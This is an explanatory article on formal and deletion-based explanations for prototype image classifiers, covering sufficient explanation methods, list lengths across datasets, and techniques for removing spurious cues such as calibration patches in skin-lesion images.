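The question comes from research that applies formal logic to classifiers. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) gives the example of Susan, an applicant whom a classifier admits because she passed the entrance exam and has a high grade average. These two facts are a sufficient reason if the classifier would admit every applicant who shares them, whatever else their application contains.

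A set of facts about prototype activations is sufficient if it guarantees the prediction whatever the remaining activations are. Soria and colleagues call such a set an abductive latent explanation. "Abductive" refers to reasoning from a result back to conditions that would produce it, and "latent" means that these conditions concern the encoder's features, not the pixels.

A list of all the activations always guarantees the prediction, because the linear layer receives nothing else. The challenge is to find a short list that is also sufficient. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) distinguishes two standards of shortness. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if dropping any of its activations would break the guarantee, and cardinality-minimal if no other sufficient set has fewer activations. A subset-minimal set can be much larger than a cardinality-minimal one.

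### Working down the list

The simplest method, called top-k, keeps ProtoPNet's habit of listing prototypes by activation but lets the model determine where the list ends.

1. Add the prototype with the highest remaining activation to the list, together with its value.
2. Assume that every unlisted activation lies somewhere between 0 and the lowest value on the list.
3. For each rival class, construct the worst case. Raise an unlisted activation to its maximum if the prototype's weight for the rival is at least as large as its weight for the predicted class. Otherwise, lower it to 0.
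4. Stop if the predicted class still beats every rival. If not, return to step 1.

Step 3 only requires checking the ends of each range. The margin between two classes is a weighted sum of the activations, so it is lowest when each activation is at one end of its range.

The table applies the method to the original penguin picture.

| Prototype | Worst case with only the royal beak listed | Worst case with the royal beak and neck patch listed |
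|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 8 | 3 |
| Emperor yellow neck patch | 8 | 3 (listed) |
| Black back, white belly | 8 | 3 |
| Royal beak | 8 (listed) | 8 (listed) |
| Royal yellow crests | 0 | 0 |
| **Emperor score** | **216** | **81** |
| **Royal score** | **120** | **95** |

With only the royal beak on the list, the emperor could win by 96 points. Adding the neck patch guarantees that the royal penguin wins by at least 14 points, so these two prototypes form a sufficient set.

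The second prototype on the list is evidence for the emperor. It helps the guarantee by fixing the neck patch at 3 instead of a possible 8, which removes 50 points of risk, and by lowering the ceiling for the other unlisted prototypes from 8 to 3, which removes another 60.

Showing the prototypes that contribute most to the royal penguin's score may not guarantee the prediction. The royal beak and the crests supply 110 of its 115 points, but if every other activation could be as high as 8, the emperor could still win by 216 to 150. The guarantee requires a limit on the evidence for the emperor, which the crests do not provide. A sufficient list can therefore include prototypes that support the emperor. Unless the display marks which class each prototype supports, readers may take them all as reasons for the prediction.

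The method records exact activations, and few other pictures would have a royal beak at exactly 8 and a neck patch at exactly 3. In this small model, the same arithmetic shows more generally that if the royal beak scores at least 7 and no other prototype scores above 3, the royal penguin wins by at least 70 − 30 − 30 − 6 = 4 points.

### Is activation the best order?

Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020) prove in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* that a different order gives the shortest list for a linear classifier with two classes. For each input, they calculate how far the margin would fall if that input moved from its actual value to its worst possible value. They list the inputs from the largest fall to the smallest, and stop once the falls for the unlisted inputs add up to less than the original margin.

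Suppose each penguin activation can lie between 0 and 10, and the royal penguin leads by 68 points. Changing a single activation could reduce that lead by up to 90 points for the emperor beak, 80 for the royal beak, 70 for the neck patch, 30 for the crests, and 18 for the black back and white belly. If the explanation shows the first three, the remaining prototypes can reduce the lead by at most 48 points, so three prototypes are enough to guarantee the prediction.

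The emperor beak comes first on this list, although its activation of only 1 makes it one of the two weakest matches in the picture. A clear emperor beak would have taken up to 90 points from the royal penguin, so the near absence of one is the most useful fact for the guarantee. If prototypes were chosen by activation instead, the guarantee would need at least four.

Top-k needed only two prototypes because it also uses the fact that no unlisted prototype in the model has an activation above 3. Showing those two prototypes without stating this limit does not guarantee the prediction.

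With 200 species, a single list of prototypes must guarantee that the predicted species outscores each of the other 199. The prototypes would be sorted differently for each of those species, so sorting them once no longer finds the shortest list. Soria and colleagues describe their top-k sets as cardinality-minimal, but they are minimal only among lists that follow the order of activation.

### Using distances between prototypes

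Soria and colleagues also propose two methods that, unlike top-k, use the positions of patches and prototypes in feature space. Each fact in these methods consists of a patch, a prototype and the similarity between them.

One method relies on the triangle inequality, which says that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. The distances between prototypes are the same for every picture, so the software can calculate them in advance. Suppose a patch is 1 away from one prototype, and a second prototype is 5 away from the first. The patch must then be between 4 and 6 away from the second. Under ProtoPNet's formula, its similarity to the second prototype is between about 0.03 and 0.06.

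A single pair thus limits how similar one patch can be to each prototype in the model. But a prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch, so the activation has a low upper bound only if every patch's similarity to that prototype does.

The other method combines several distances. If a patch is 3 away from one prototype and 4 away from another, it lies on two spheres centred on the prototypes. In three dimensions, these spheres meet in a circle. The method encloses their intersection in the smallest possible sphere, whose radius is the height of the triangle formed by the patch and the two prototypes. If the prototypes are 5 apart, that radius is 3 × 4 / 5 = 2.4, and the centre is on the line between them, 1.8 from the first. A third prototype 10 from this centre must be between 7.6 and 12.4 from the patch. Each additional pair shrinks the sphere or leaves it the same size.

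Neither method always gives the narrower range. If the third prototype lies at a right angle to the line between the other two, the triangle inequality gives a wider range than the sphere does, from about 7.2 to 13.2. If it lies on that line, beyond the second prototype, the triangle inequality gives 8.8 to 10.8, much narrower than the sphere's range.

Both methods begin with a forward pass, which adds pairs until the worst case no longer changes the prediction. Some of the early pairs may be unnecessary by then, so a backward pass removes pairs one at a time, tests the guarantee again and restores the pair if the guarantee fails. Each pair has to be tested only once, because if removing a pair from a set breaks the guarantee, removing it from any smaller subset does too. The final set is subset-minimal for the chosen bounds.

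Formal methods that work on pixels usually have to call a solver, a separate program that searches for inputs that break the guarantee. That search can take exponential time. The methods for prototypes need no solver, and their number of steps grows only with the square of the explanation's length.

### How long the lists are

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image collections, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows how many prototypes the top-k method had to list.

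| Collection | Prototypes in the model | Average list | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | – |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Oxford Pet (cats and dogs) | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
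| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Only the digit model has an average below ten. On CIFAR-100, the list contains about 90% of the prototypes.

The number of classes does not explain the differences. The car model chooses between 196 classes and needs about 25 prototypes, while the CIFAR-100 model chooses between 100 and needs almost 900. The car model is also much more accurate (90% compared with 62%). This fits an explanation from an earlier workshop paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, in which Soria, Chihani and colleagues attribute long lists partly to a "disorganized" feature space, where prototypes of different classes are not clearly separated. Their bird model was only 68% accurate, and its lists averaged 427 prototypes.

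The distance-based methods count pairs of a prototype and an image patch, so their results are not directly comparable with the numbers in the table. For correct predictions on birds, the triangle inequality needed an average of 671 pairs out of a possible 98,000. To compare the methods, Soria and colleagues multiply the length of each top-k list by the number of patches. This turns the 217 prototypes into about 10,600 pairs, which makes the triangle inequality's explanation look far shorter. But a reader of the top-k list sees only 217 numbers, because one activation summarizes all 49 patches, so for that reader the list is shorter than the 671 pairs.

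Neither of the two distance-based methods produced smaller sets in every experiment. In the 2025 paper, the sphere method produced larger sets than the triangle inequality on all three collections where both finished, and it exceeded a two-day limit on the other four. In the 2026 follow-up, the sphere method produced the smaller sets for ProtoPNet on all three collections tested. On flowers, for example, it needed 675 pairs on average, compared with 5,273 for the triangle inequality.

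The 2025 paper gives an average of 6.2 pairs for the triangle inequality on MNIST. This figure is difficult to reconcile with the method, because that model has 16 patches and the follow-up paper states that a set needs at least one pair per patch.

### Long lists as a sign of error

In every collection where Soria and colleagues could compare them, wrong predictions needed more prototypes than correct ones. The ratio is largest for cars, where wrong predictions needed about 11 times as many (140.6 compared with 12.3). The researchers suggest that the number of prototypes needed could be used to measure the model's uncertainty.

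The gap is even bigger in the pair counts, but these are harder to interpret. With the triangle inequality, wrong predictions needed all 98,000 pairs on birds and all 18,130 on pets. A set of every pair explains nothing, because it repeats everything the last layers received. According to the paper's text, wrong predictions on flowers also needed every pair, but its table gives an average of 973.5 out of 16,320.

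These full sets are probably due to loose bounds as well as fragile predictions. Top-k guaranteed the incorrect bird predictions with an average of 352 of the 2,000 prototypes. Soria and colleagues also report that standard software makes errors in calculating distances, which sometimes forced them to widen the bounds.

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that an explanation's size can reveal errors. It looks for sets of pixels that guarantee a prediction as long as the other pixels change only slightly. On handwritten digits, these sets contained an average of 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones.

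A simple classifier was then trained on 500 correct and 500 wrong predictions to tell them apart from the size of the set and the model's confidence. It was right 82% of the time for digits and 73% for traffic signs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Size alone was roughly as informative as confidence alone, and confidence can be calculated without a search.

Set size was better than confidence at detecting pictures of the wrong kind. When Wu and colleagues gave their digit model pictures of traffic signs, a randomly chosen sign had a larger set than a randomly chosen digit about 98% of the time. Pictures of everyday objects had a larger set than digits 93% of the time.

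Soria and colleagues report average list sizes for prototype models but do not test whether list size predicts errors better than the margin does. The two are related because, in the sorting rule of Marques-Silva and colleagues, a small margin leaves less room for unlisted inputs, so the list has to be longer. The user may therefore learn little from a long list beyond the fact that the margin is narrow.

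### Other ways of measuring similarity

The two distance-based methods assume straight-line distances, which many newer models do not use. Soria and colleagues (2026) extend both methods to several other designs. Top-k needs only one change, because some activations can be negative, as low as −1 with cosine similarity.

For cosine similarity, the triangle inequality applies to angles. If a patch has a similarity of 0.8 to one prototype, and that prototype has a similarity of 0.6 to another, the patch's similarity to the second can be anything from 0 to 0.96. Here, a fairly good match to one prototype does little to narrow the patch's possible similarity to the other.

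For models with Gaussian prototypes, the method first uses each prototype's width to convert similarities back into straight-line distances. It then uses the spheres to set limits on those distances and converts the limits into similarities. ProtoPool subtracts the average match from the best one, so its highest possible activation is the upper limit on the best match minus the lower limit on the average.

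The argument is simpler for PIP-Net. Each patch's shares add up to 1, so an unlisted prototype's share of a patch can be at most 1 minus the listed prototypes' total share of it.

Because many of PIP-Net's weights are zero, another method can also start with the predicted class. It lists every prototype with a positive weight for that class, which determines the class's score exactly. It then calculates the highest score each other class could reach if all unlisted prototypes were fully present.

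Suppose the predicted class has 13 points. A rival has 5 points from listed prototypes, and its weights for unlisted prototypes add up to 10, so it could reach at most 15. The method then lists the prototype whose actual presence score lowers this limit most. As in the sorting rule, this prototype can be one that is absent from the picture. If it is absent and has a weight of 6, the limit falls to 9 and the prediction is safe from this rival.

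The table shows the top-k results on CUB-200 birds, with the spread around each average.

| Model | Accuracy | Prototypes listed | Share of the model's prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 ± 218 | 16% |
| Gaussian version of ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 ± 211 | 4.7% |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 ± 44 | 30.5% |
| TesNet (cosine similarity) | 86.8% | 58 ± 156 | 2.9% |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 ± 38 | 2.3% |

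For three of the models, the spread is much larger than the average. List lengths cannot be negative, so this suggests a few very long lists among many short ones. A typical PIP-Net prediction probably needs fewer than 18 prototypes, while a few need many more.

Soria and colleagues prefer to compare designs by the percentage of prototypes listed, because models differ in how many they have. ProtoPool does worse than ProtoPNet on this measure, although ProtoPool's lists are much shorter. The absolute number matters more to someone reading the list, and a small percentage can make a long explanation seem short. On flowers, PIP-Net's method based on shares of a patch needed only 0.2% of all possible pairs, but that was still 250 pairs.

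The ranking of designs is not very reliable, because each result comes from one trained model. Both papers include a ProtoPNet for CUB-200 with an accuracy of about 84%, but one needed an average of 239 prototypes and the other 314. That difference of 75 is larger than any gap between the four other designs in the table, except the gap of 77 between PIP-Net and the Gaussian model.

PIP-Net's advantage also depends on the method and the dataset. On pets, starting from the predicted class shortened its lists from 131 prototypes to 30. On birds, the same method needed 28.1% of the prototypes, while top-k needed 2.3%.

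Top-k took at most about two seconds per picture for all five bird models. The distance-based methods were much slower. The one using spheres averaged 41 minutes per picture for ProtoPNet, and neither finished within the time limit for TesNet or the Gaussian model.

### Are the usual explanations misleading?

Soria and colleagues conclude from their 2025 results that "nearly all original ProtoPNet explanations" are misleading, because such explanations show about ten prototypes, while guaranteeing the prediction required more than ten on average in six of the seven collections.

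For correct predictions on cars, the average list had 12.3 prototypes, but most lists could have been shorter than ten if a few were very long. The evidence that ten prototypes are too few is stronger for birds. In the workshop paper, the ten most activated prototypes were "never enough". In the 2026 results, if the printed spread of 218 is a standard deviation, Cantelli's inequality (a general statistical limit) implies that at most about a third of the bird predictions could have had lists of ten or fewer.

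Soria and colleagues prove that a list that passes their worst-case test is sufficient, but a list that fails may still be sufficient, because the worst case is a combination of activations and there may be no picture that produces it. Even the penguin counterexample is a set of five numbers, without a photograph that produces them.

Allowing impossible combinations can make the lists longer than necessary. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, prove that any sufficient reason found without excluding impossible cases contains one that is sufficient when only possible cases count. The contained reason is sometimes shorter.

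In one example, a company uses a classifier to choose students for interviews. The classifier selects a student who took probability and artificial intelligence but not logic, and all three facts are necessary to guarantee that prediction. But the university requires probability for the artificial intelligence course. Once the method takes this rule into account, the fact about probability becomes unnecessary.

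The same could happen with penguins. Suppose that when the royal beak scores 8, no real picture scores above 2 for an emperor beak or above 3 for an emperor neck patch. With only the royal beak listed, the worst case is 120 to 106 in favour of the royal penguin. The one-prototype explanation would then be sufficient, because the counterexample could not occur.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that using such rules makes a minimal explanation much harder to find, and that some of the resulting explanations are irrelevant. Suppose a model had a prototype for pink feet with no weight in the last layer, and pink feet only ever appeared together with a strong royal beak. Pink feet would then be a sufficient reason for "royal penguin", even though they don't contribute to its score. Cooper and Amgoud avoid this by preferring explanations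 that cover more of the possible cases.

For an image model, it is also unclear which combinations of activations are possible. Soria and colleagues define their guarantee for every input the model could receive, including pictures altered to deceive it. Sacha and colleagues lowered an activation by 75% with small changes to pixels outside the prototype's box, so a combination that never occurs in ordinary photographs might occur in an altered one. Covering altered pictures matters more for a security system than for an app that identifies birds.

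"Misleading" is also a strong word for an explanation that leaves something out. The royal beak did supply 80 of the royal penguin's 115 points in the original picture, even if another picture with the same beak would get a different prediction. A list of the largest contributions summarises one case. It becomes misleading if the reader takes it as a rule for other cases, which the phrase "because it has a royal beak" does encourage.

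The guarantee covers only the steps after the encoder, so it cannot show that the "royal beak" prototype responds to beaks. In the workshop paper, Soria and colleagues write that it would be "dishonest" to call an explanation with hundreds of prototypes interpretable, but they still prefer a sufficient explanation to a short one. The 2025 paper presents the long lists as a finding about the models rather than a defect of the method.

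The length of the lists depends partly on how developers build the model. Soria and colleagues tested unpruned models, and they note that deleting or merging prototypes would automatically shorten the lists. Training can also help. When Wu and colleagues trained a digit classifier on deliberately distorted pictures to make it more robust, the pixel sets for its correct predictions shrank from 177 to 128 pixels.

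### Guarantees that allow exceptions

Another way to shorten the list is to ask for less than certainty. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) studies sets of facts that preserve the prediction with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes this approach as a response to the limits of human cognition.

In the penguin example, suppose an explanation lists only the royal beak, which has an activation of 8. If the other four activations are independent and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 8, the model would predict "royal penguin" about 85% of the time. Listing only the royal beak would therefore meet a standard of 80% but not 95%.

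The result depends on the assumed probabilities. Real activations are not independent. For example, a photograph with a clear royal beak is more likely to show crests than an emperor's neck patch, which would raise the figure. One could estimate the figure by collecting photographs with a similar royal-beak activation and counting how many the model classifies as royal. But in a model with 2,000 prototypes, few photographs would closely match a list of even ten activations, so the estimate would become less reliable as the explanation included more of them.

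## What happens to the prediction when a prototype is removed?

A sufficient set guarantees the prediction, but it doesn't show whether any particular prototype in the set was necessary. Deleting a prototype and recalculating the class scores tests this directly. Deletion can also repair a model, for example when a doctor notices that one of its prototypes shows a coloured sticker instead of a skin lesion.

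### What "removed" means

In the penguin model of Soria and colleagues, the royal penguin wins 115 points to 47. Setting the royal beak's activation to 0 removes 80 points, so the emperor penguin wins 47 to 35. But few pictures would score exactly 0 for a royal beak. If the activation drops to an average value of 2 instead, the royal penguin still wins 55 to 47. The prediction changes only if the replacement value is below 1.2.

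One can also remove a prototype by hiding the region it matched, or by deleting it and refitting the remaining weights. The last row of the table shows the result if refitting doubles the weight of the royal's crests from 15 to 30.

| How the royal beak is removed | Emperor | Royal | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not removed | 47 | 115 | Royal |
| Activation set to 0 | 47 | 35 | Emperor |
| Activation set to an average of 2 | 47 | 55 | Royal |
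| Patch 4 hidden | 47 | 55 | Royal |
| Activation set to 0, crests' weight doubled | 47 | 65 | Royal |

When patch 4 is hidden, patch 3 becomes the best match for the royal beak, with a score of 2. This assumes that hiding one patch leaves the others unchanged, which is unlikely in a real encoder because each patch can depend on the whole picture.

Hiding the patch shows whether the rest of the image supports the same prediction. Refitting shows whether the model could work without the prototype, but it shows little about how the model reached the original prediction.

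When the last layer is linear, changing one prototype's activation gives no new information about the size of its effect. Setting the royal beak's activation to 0 reduces the margin by its margin contribution, 80 points, and setting it to the average reduces the margin by its Shapley value, 60 points. The change does show whether the prediction flips, but a prototype can have a large effect without flipping it. For example, deleting the emperor's neck patch widens the royal penguin's lead from 68 points to 98.

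### Two copies of the same prototype

Suppose training had produced two identical royal beak prototypes, each with a weight of 5, instead of one with a weight of 10. Each would contribute 40 points, so the class scores would stay the same. Deleting either copy would still leave the royal penguin ahead by 75 to 47. Someone who tested the prototypes one at a time would conclude that the prediction didn't depend on the royal beak, but deleting both copies would make the emperor win.

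Duplicates also distort rankings. If three copies shared the weight equally, each would contribute 26.7 points, and the crests would top the list with 30. The remedy is to group similar prototypes, add up their contributions and delete them together. Trying every combination is impractical because 2,000 prototypes form almost two million pairs alone.

### How many prototypes take part?

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net using 22 measures, several of which concern redundancy and the size of explanations. They trained each model four times on each of four image collections: birds (CUB-200), cars (Stanford Cars), ten kinds of animal against varying backgrounds (NICO), and animals with up to 49 visible attributes to identify (AWA2). They also tested a pruned ProtoPNet, after a standard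 procedure had deleted prototypes not clearly tied to one class.

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy, the number of prototypes with at least one nonzero weight, and the average number of prototypes active in a picture. A prototype counts as active if its activation is more than 10% of the highest activation in that picture.

| Collection | ProtoPNet | Pruned ProtoPNet | ProtoPool | PIP-Net |
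|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 70.2% / 2,000 / 1,348 | 69.1% / 1,892 / 1,262 | 67.3% / 205 / 168 | 74.0% / 858 / 68 |
| Stanford Cars | 82.6% / 1,960 / 1,198 | 81.8% / 1,786 / 1,080 | 83.3% / 201 / 170 | 85.8% / 514 / 69 |
| NICO | 90.0% / 50 / 16 | 90.2% / 50 / 16 | 89.9% / 50 / 3 | 91.4% / 214 / 71 |
| AWA2 | 43.9% / 490 / 184 | 40.6% / 468 / 186 | 46.3% / 168 / 88 | 62.4% / 206 / 70 |

Only a small fraction of the 1,348 active prototypes in a typical bird picture affect the predicted species' score. In ProtoPNet's bird model, 99.3% of the weights are zero, leaving about 2,800 nonzero weights, or 14 per species. A complete breakdown of one species' score therefore has about 14 entries on average, and a comparison of two species has at most about 28.

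PIP-Net's count is also hard to interpret. It stays between 68 and 71 on all four collections, while the number of prototypes with nonzero weights ranges from 206 to 858. The formula counts every active prototype, including those with zero weight, so the result may reflect the size of the patch grid more than the decision. The original PIP-Net paper, which used a finer grid and a different counting rule, found about ten prototypes per bird picture.

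Pruning is a deletion test on a large scale. It removed about 108 prototypes from the bird model and 175 from the car model, and accuracy fell by about one percentage point in each. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that the deleted prototypes, which they presume showed mostly background, played a significant role. The evidence is weak because the drops are about as large as the variation between training runs. On NICO, *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* lists 50 prototypes both before and after pruning, yet the accuracy differs slightly.

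Judging by the weights, the remaining prototypes seem to have partly compensated for the deleted ones. The car model had fewer prototypes after pruning, but its number of nonzero weights rose from about 2,500 to about 4,300. The count after pruning varied widely between runs. Pruning did not reliably remove background prototypes.

Schlinge and colleagues measured redundancy by comparing the feature vectors and best-match locations of the five most active prototypes in each picture. Identical prototypes would have a distance of zero on both measures. ProtoPNet's prototypes were close together on both, so several entries in a breakdown may reflect much the same evidence. PIP-Net's prototypes almost always matched different places. The researchers present these results only in charts with rescaled axes, so it is hard to tell how much redundancy there was.

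All these models were less accurate than the original versions, by 5 to 10 percentage points for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool on birds and cars. Schlinge and colleagues used shorter feature vectors and a different training procedure, so the figures may not apply to better-trained models.

### Switching prototypes off

The simplest correction is to set all of an unwanted prototype's weights to zero and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, tried this on photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign lesions in the collection were photographed next to coloured calibration patches, but none of the malignant ones were, so a model can learn to treat a coloured patch as evidence that a lesion is benign.

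The researchers found 43 prototypes that often matched coloured patches and switched those prototypes off. They also pasted coloured patches into pictures of malignant lesions to see whether the model's prediction would change.

| Test pictures | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All original pictures | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| Benign, with coloured patches | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Malignant, original | 67.0% | 69.3% |
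| Malignant, with coloured patches pasted in | 9.1% | 65.7% |

Pasting a coloured patch into a picture made the model miss most of the cancers it would otherwise have found. Switching off the 43 prototypes almost eliminated this effect. The remaining gap between 69.3% and 65.7% may be because other prototypes still respond to the patches, or because the patches cover useful parts of some pictures.

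The benign pictures show that a deletion test can mislead. After the correction, the average number of prototypes found in a benign picture with a coloured patch fell from 13.6 to 2.6, but the predictions hardly changed. Judged on these pictures alone, the coloured patches would have seemed unimportant, because the model had enough other evidence for "benign". Their influence became clear only when the researchers pasted them into pictures with evidence for the other class.

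In a second example, with hip X-rays, 20 of the 42 prototypes for "fracture" responded only to a view that hospital staff use for patients who cannot move. Such patients often have a fracture, so the view predicts the diagnosis. When Nauta and colleagues switched off the prototypes for this view, about half the X-rays taken from it received zero points for both classes, and the model abstained. For these X-rays, the type of view had been the model's only evidence of a fracture.

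### Why the unwanted cue can survive

Deleting a prototype removes one route from the encoder to the class scores. If other prototypes respond to the same cue, that cue can still affect the prediction.

Suppose the two copies of the royal beak respond to a photographer's watermark, and a user notices and deletes only one of them. The watermark still adds 40 points to the royal penguin's score. Refitting the last layer can then raise the other copy's weight from 5 to 10, which restores the original score of 115 and leaves every prediction the same as before the deletion.

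In Gautam and colleagues' stop-sign experiment, retraining the last layer also undid most of the effect of deleting two prototypes for a yellow square. A user relying on ProtoPNet's heat maps would have had no reason to delete the other prototypes.

Switching off prototypes also leaves the encoder unchanged, so patches can still contain information about the cue. A prototype whose box shows only a beak may depend on pixels outside the box.

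### Retraining the model to avoid a cue

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a method that retrains the whole model after a user rejects a prototype. It shows the user the training pictures that activate each prototype most. If a match looks wrong, the software cuts out the region that contains 95% of the activation and adds it to a list of forbidden examples. The user can also mark good matches, which go on a list of examples to keep.

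The software then trains the encoder, prototypes and weights with two extra penalties:

total loss = ordinary ProtoPNet loss + λ₁ × forgetting loss + λ₂ × remembering loss

For each class, the forgetting loss takes the strongest activation of any of its prototypes on any forbidden example, then averages these values over the classes. The remembering loss takes each class's weakest activation on an example to keep, averages these values and reverses the sign, so it falls as the prototypes activate more strongly on those examples. Because the forgetting loss covers all of a class's prototypes, it also penalizes a duplicate that replaces the rejected prototype.

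In an experiment with five bird species, Bontempelli and colleagues added coloured squares to the training pictures of three species but not to the test pictures. With one forbidden example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well as a ProtoPNet trained without squares. An earlier method, which asks people to mark the relevant pixels, did worse even with every training picture marked.

A model can learn new unwanted cues after a correction. On another set of five bird species, the researchers rejected a prototype that showed tree branches, and the model then learned one that showed a chain. All the prototypes were acceptable after two rounds of feedback. The average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, rose from 0.56 to 0.62.

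The improvement was larger when the model had to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A previous study had shown that classifiers trained on these data rely on text and other marks in the images. After several rounds of feedback, the F1 score on X-rays from other collections rose from 0.26 to 0.54. The model was still far from reliable, but it depended less on features specific to its training images.

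### Choosing among equally good weights

Retraining the whole model is slow, and it may not remove every cue the user rejected. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents Proto-RSet, a method that keeps the encoder and prototypes fixed and looks for other last-layer weights that work almost as well. A Rashomon set is a collection of models whose errors are all close to the lowest possible. Proto-RSet describes such a set with a formula, so it can find a model that doesn't use a given prototype in seconds.

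Each prototype may add points only to its own class, which reduces the bird model's 400,000 weights to 2,000. If w* is the list of weights with the lowest training loss, the loss for any nearby list w is approximately

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H describes how quickly the loss grows as the weights move away from w*. In most of the experiments, Donnelly and colleagues accept any weights whose loss is at most 10% above the minimum. These weights form an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per prototype.

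Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the possible weights to a flat slice through the ellipsoid. If the slice is empty, the software warns the user that the model needs that prototype. When two prototypes are identical, the ellipsoid is very long in one direction, because moving weight from one copy to the other barely changes the loss. Either copy is then easy to remove, and its weight moves to the other.

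Donnelly and colleagues observed such a transfer with the least auklet, a bird. When they removed one of its prototypes, the weight of another rose from 5.014 to 9.029. In another case, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of one that looked fairly different. A breakdown calculated before a prototype is removed no longer describes the edited model, even for the prototypes that remain.

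Donnelly and colleagues compared Proto-RSet with other methods in a study with 31 online participants. They added coloured squares to the training pictures of 100 bird species and asked participants to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square. On average, participants removed 80.8 of the 1,509 prototypes in 33.6 minutes. They then used four methods to apply each participant's choices.

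| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | 0.0 minutes | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Set the weights to zero, then retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 ± 0.7 |

Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet did. But this version of retraining only penalised the weights of rejected prototypes instead of fixing them at zero. In a separate experiment, Donnelly and colleagues found that some of these weights grew back, and the problem worsened as they rejected more prototypes.

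They also checked one participant's corrected models for prototypes that still focused on squares. This participant had found all 27 of the clearest examples. There were 21 such prototypes (6.3% of those in use) after ProtoPDebug and seven (0.5%) after Proto-RSet, all seven of which the participant had overlooked.

The accuracy figures don't show whether the edited models ignore the squares, because the pictures used to measure accuracy contained no squares. Pasting squares into pictures of the wrong species, as Nauta and colleagues did with coloured patches, would have tested this directly. The participants were also a selected group, because the researchers excluded 20 of the 51 people who completed the task. Those 20 had found too few of the clearest examples or removed too many prototypes from pictures without squares.

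Proto-RSet's warning proved useful for a model that sorts skin lesions into seven categories. Ten of the model's 21 prototypes either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%, but Proto-RSet reported that it could not remove the tenth. When the researchers removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

That prototype was essential only because the model had no good substitute. Donnelly and colleagues added 25 candidate prototypes taken from random patches of the training images, then deleted the ten original problem prototypes and nine new ones that showed background. The final model had 27 prototypes and was as accurate as the original.

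### Splitting a prototype in two

Some prototypes are worth keeping but mix several features. If a prototype sometimes matches a head and sometimes a wing, a reader who sees that it added 10 points can't interpret this. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, which lets users split such a prototype in PIP-Net.

The user sorts the prototype's best-matching image regions into concept A, concept B or "something else". The software copies the prototype and its class weights. Because each patch's shares among the prototypes must add up to 1, a patch that belonged almost entirely to the old prototype now belongs about half to each copy. If the class weight is 10, each copy adds about 5 points, so the total hardly changes.

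Training then separates the copies. The loss is the negative logarithm of the first copy's activation on regions showing A and of the second copy's activation on regions showing B, with a penalty if either copy activates too strongly on regions that belong to other prototypes. The encoder and all other prototypes stay fixed. Finally, the software gives both copies new class weights and trains these weights for one pass through the data.

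On birds, splitting ten prototypes left accuracy at 84.3%. The prototypes' purity, which measures how often their best matches show the same body part, rose from 0.84 to 0.90.

Michalski and colleagues also asked 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets, to judge and split prototypes. An algorithm chose the ten prototypes in each collection that seemed most mixed. Participants agreed that 92% of the bird prototypes, 86% of the car prototypes and 71% of the pet prototypes were inconsistent. After the split, they rated 80% to 88% of the new prototypes as more consistent.

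People agreed on how to sort the regions 89% of the time for birds but only 50% for pets. The researchers suspect that some pet prototypes contained more than two features. A user could split these prototypes repeatedly, but this may reduce accuracy. On the computer-generated FunnyBirds collection, accuracy fell as the number of split prototypes grew.

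## Can people work out the model's decision from the prototypes shown?

A breakdown can match the model's arithmetic exactly and still be useless to the reader. To test whether an explanation helps, researchers show it to people without the prediction and ask which class the model chose. The share of correct guesses measures simulatability, or how well people can predict the model's decision from its explanation. That share has to be compared with chance, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four.

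People can guess the model's decision wrong for at least three reasons, all of which can occur with the penguin model. One is that a person's judgment of similarity can differ from the model's score. The model matches patch 4 to the royal beak with a score of 8, but someone who thinks the patch looks like an emperor's beak will guess "emperor".

An explanation can also show too few prototypes, such as only the royal beak for a picture that the model classifies as an emperor penguin.

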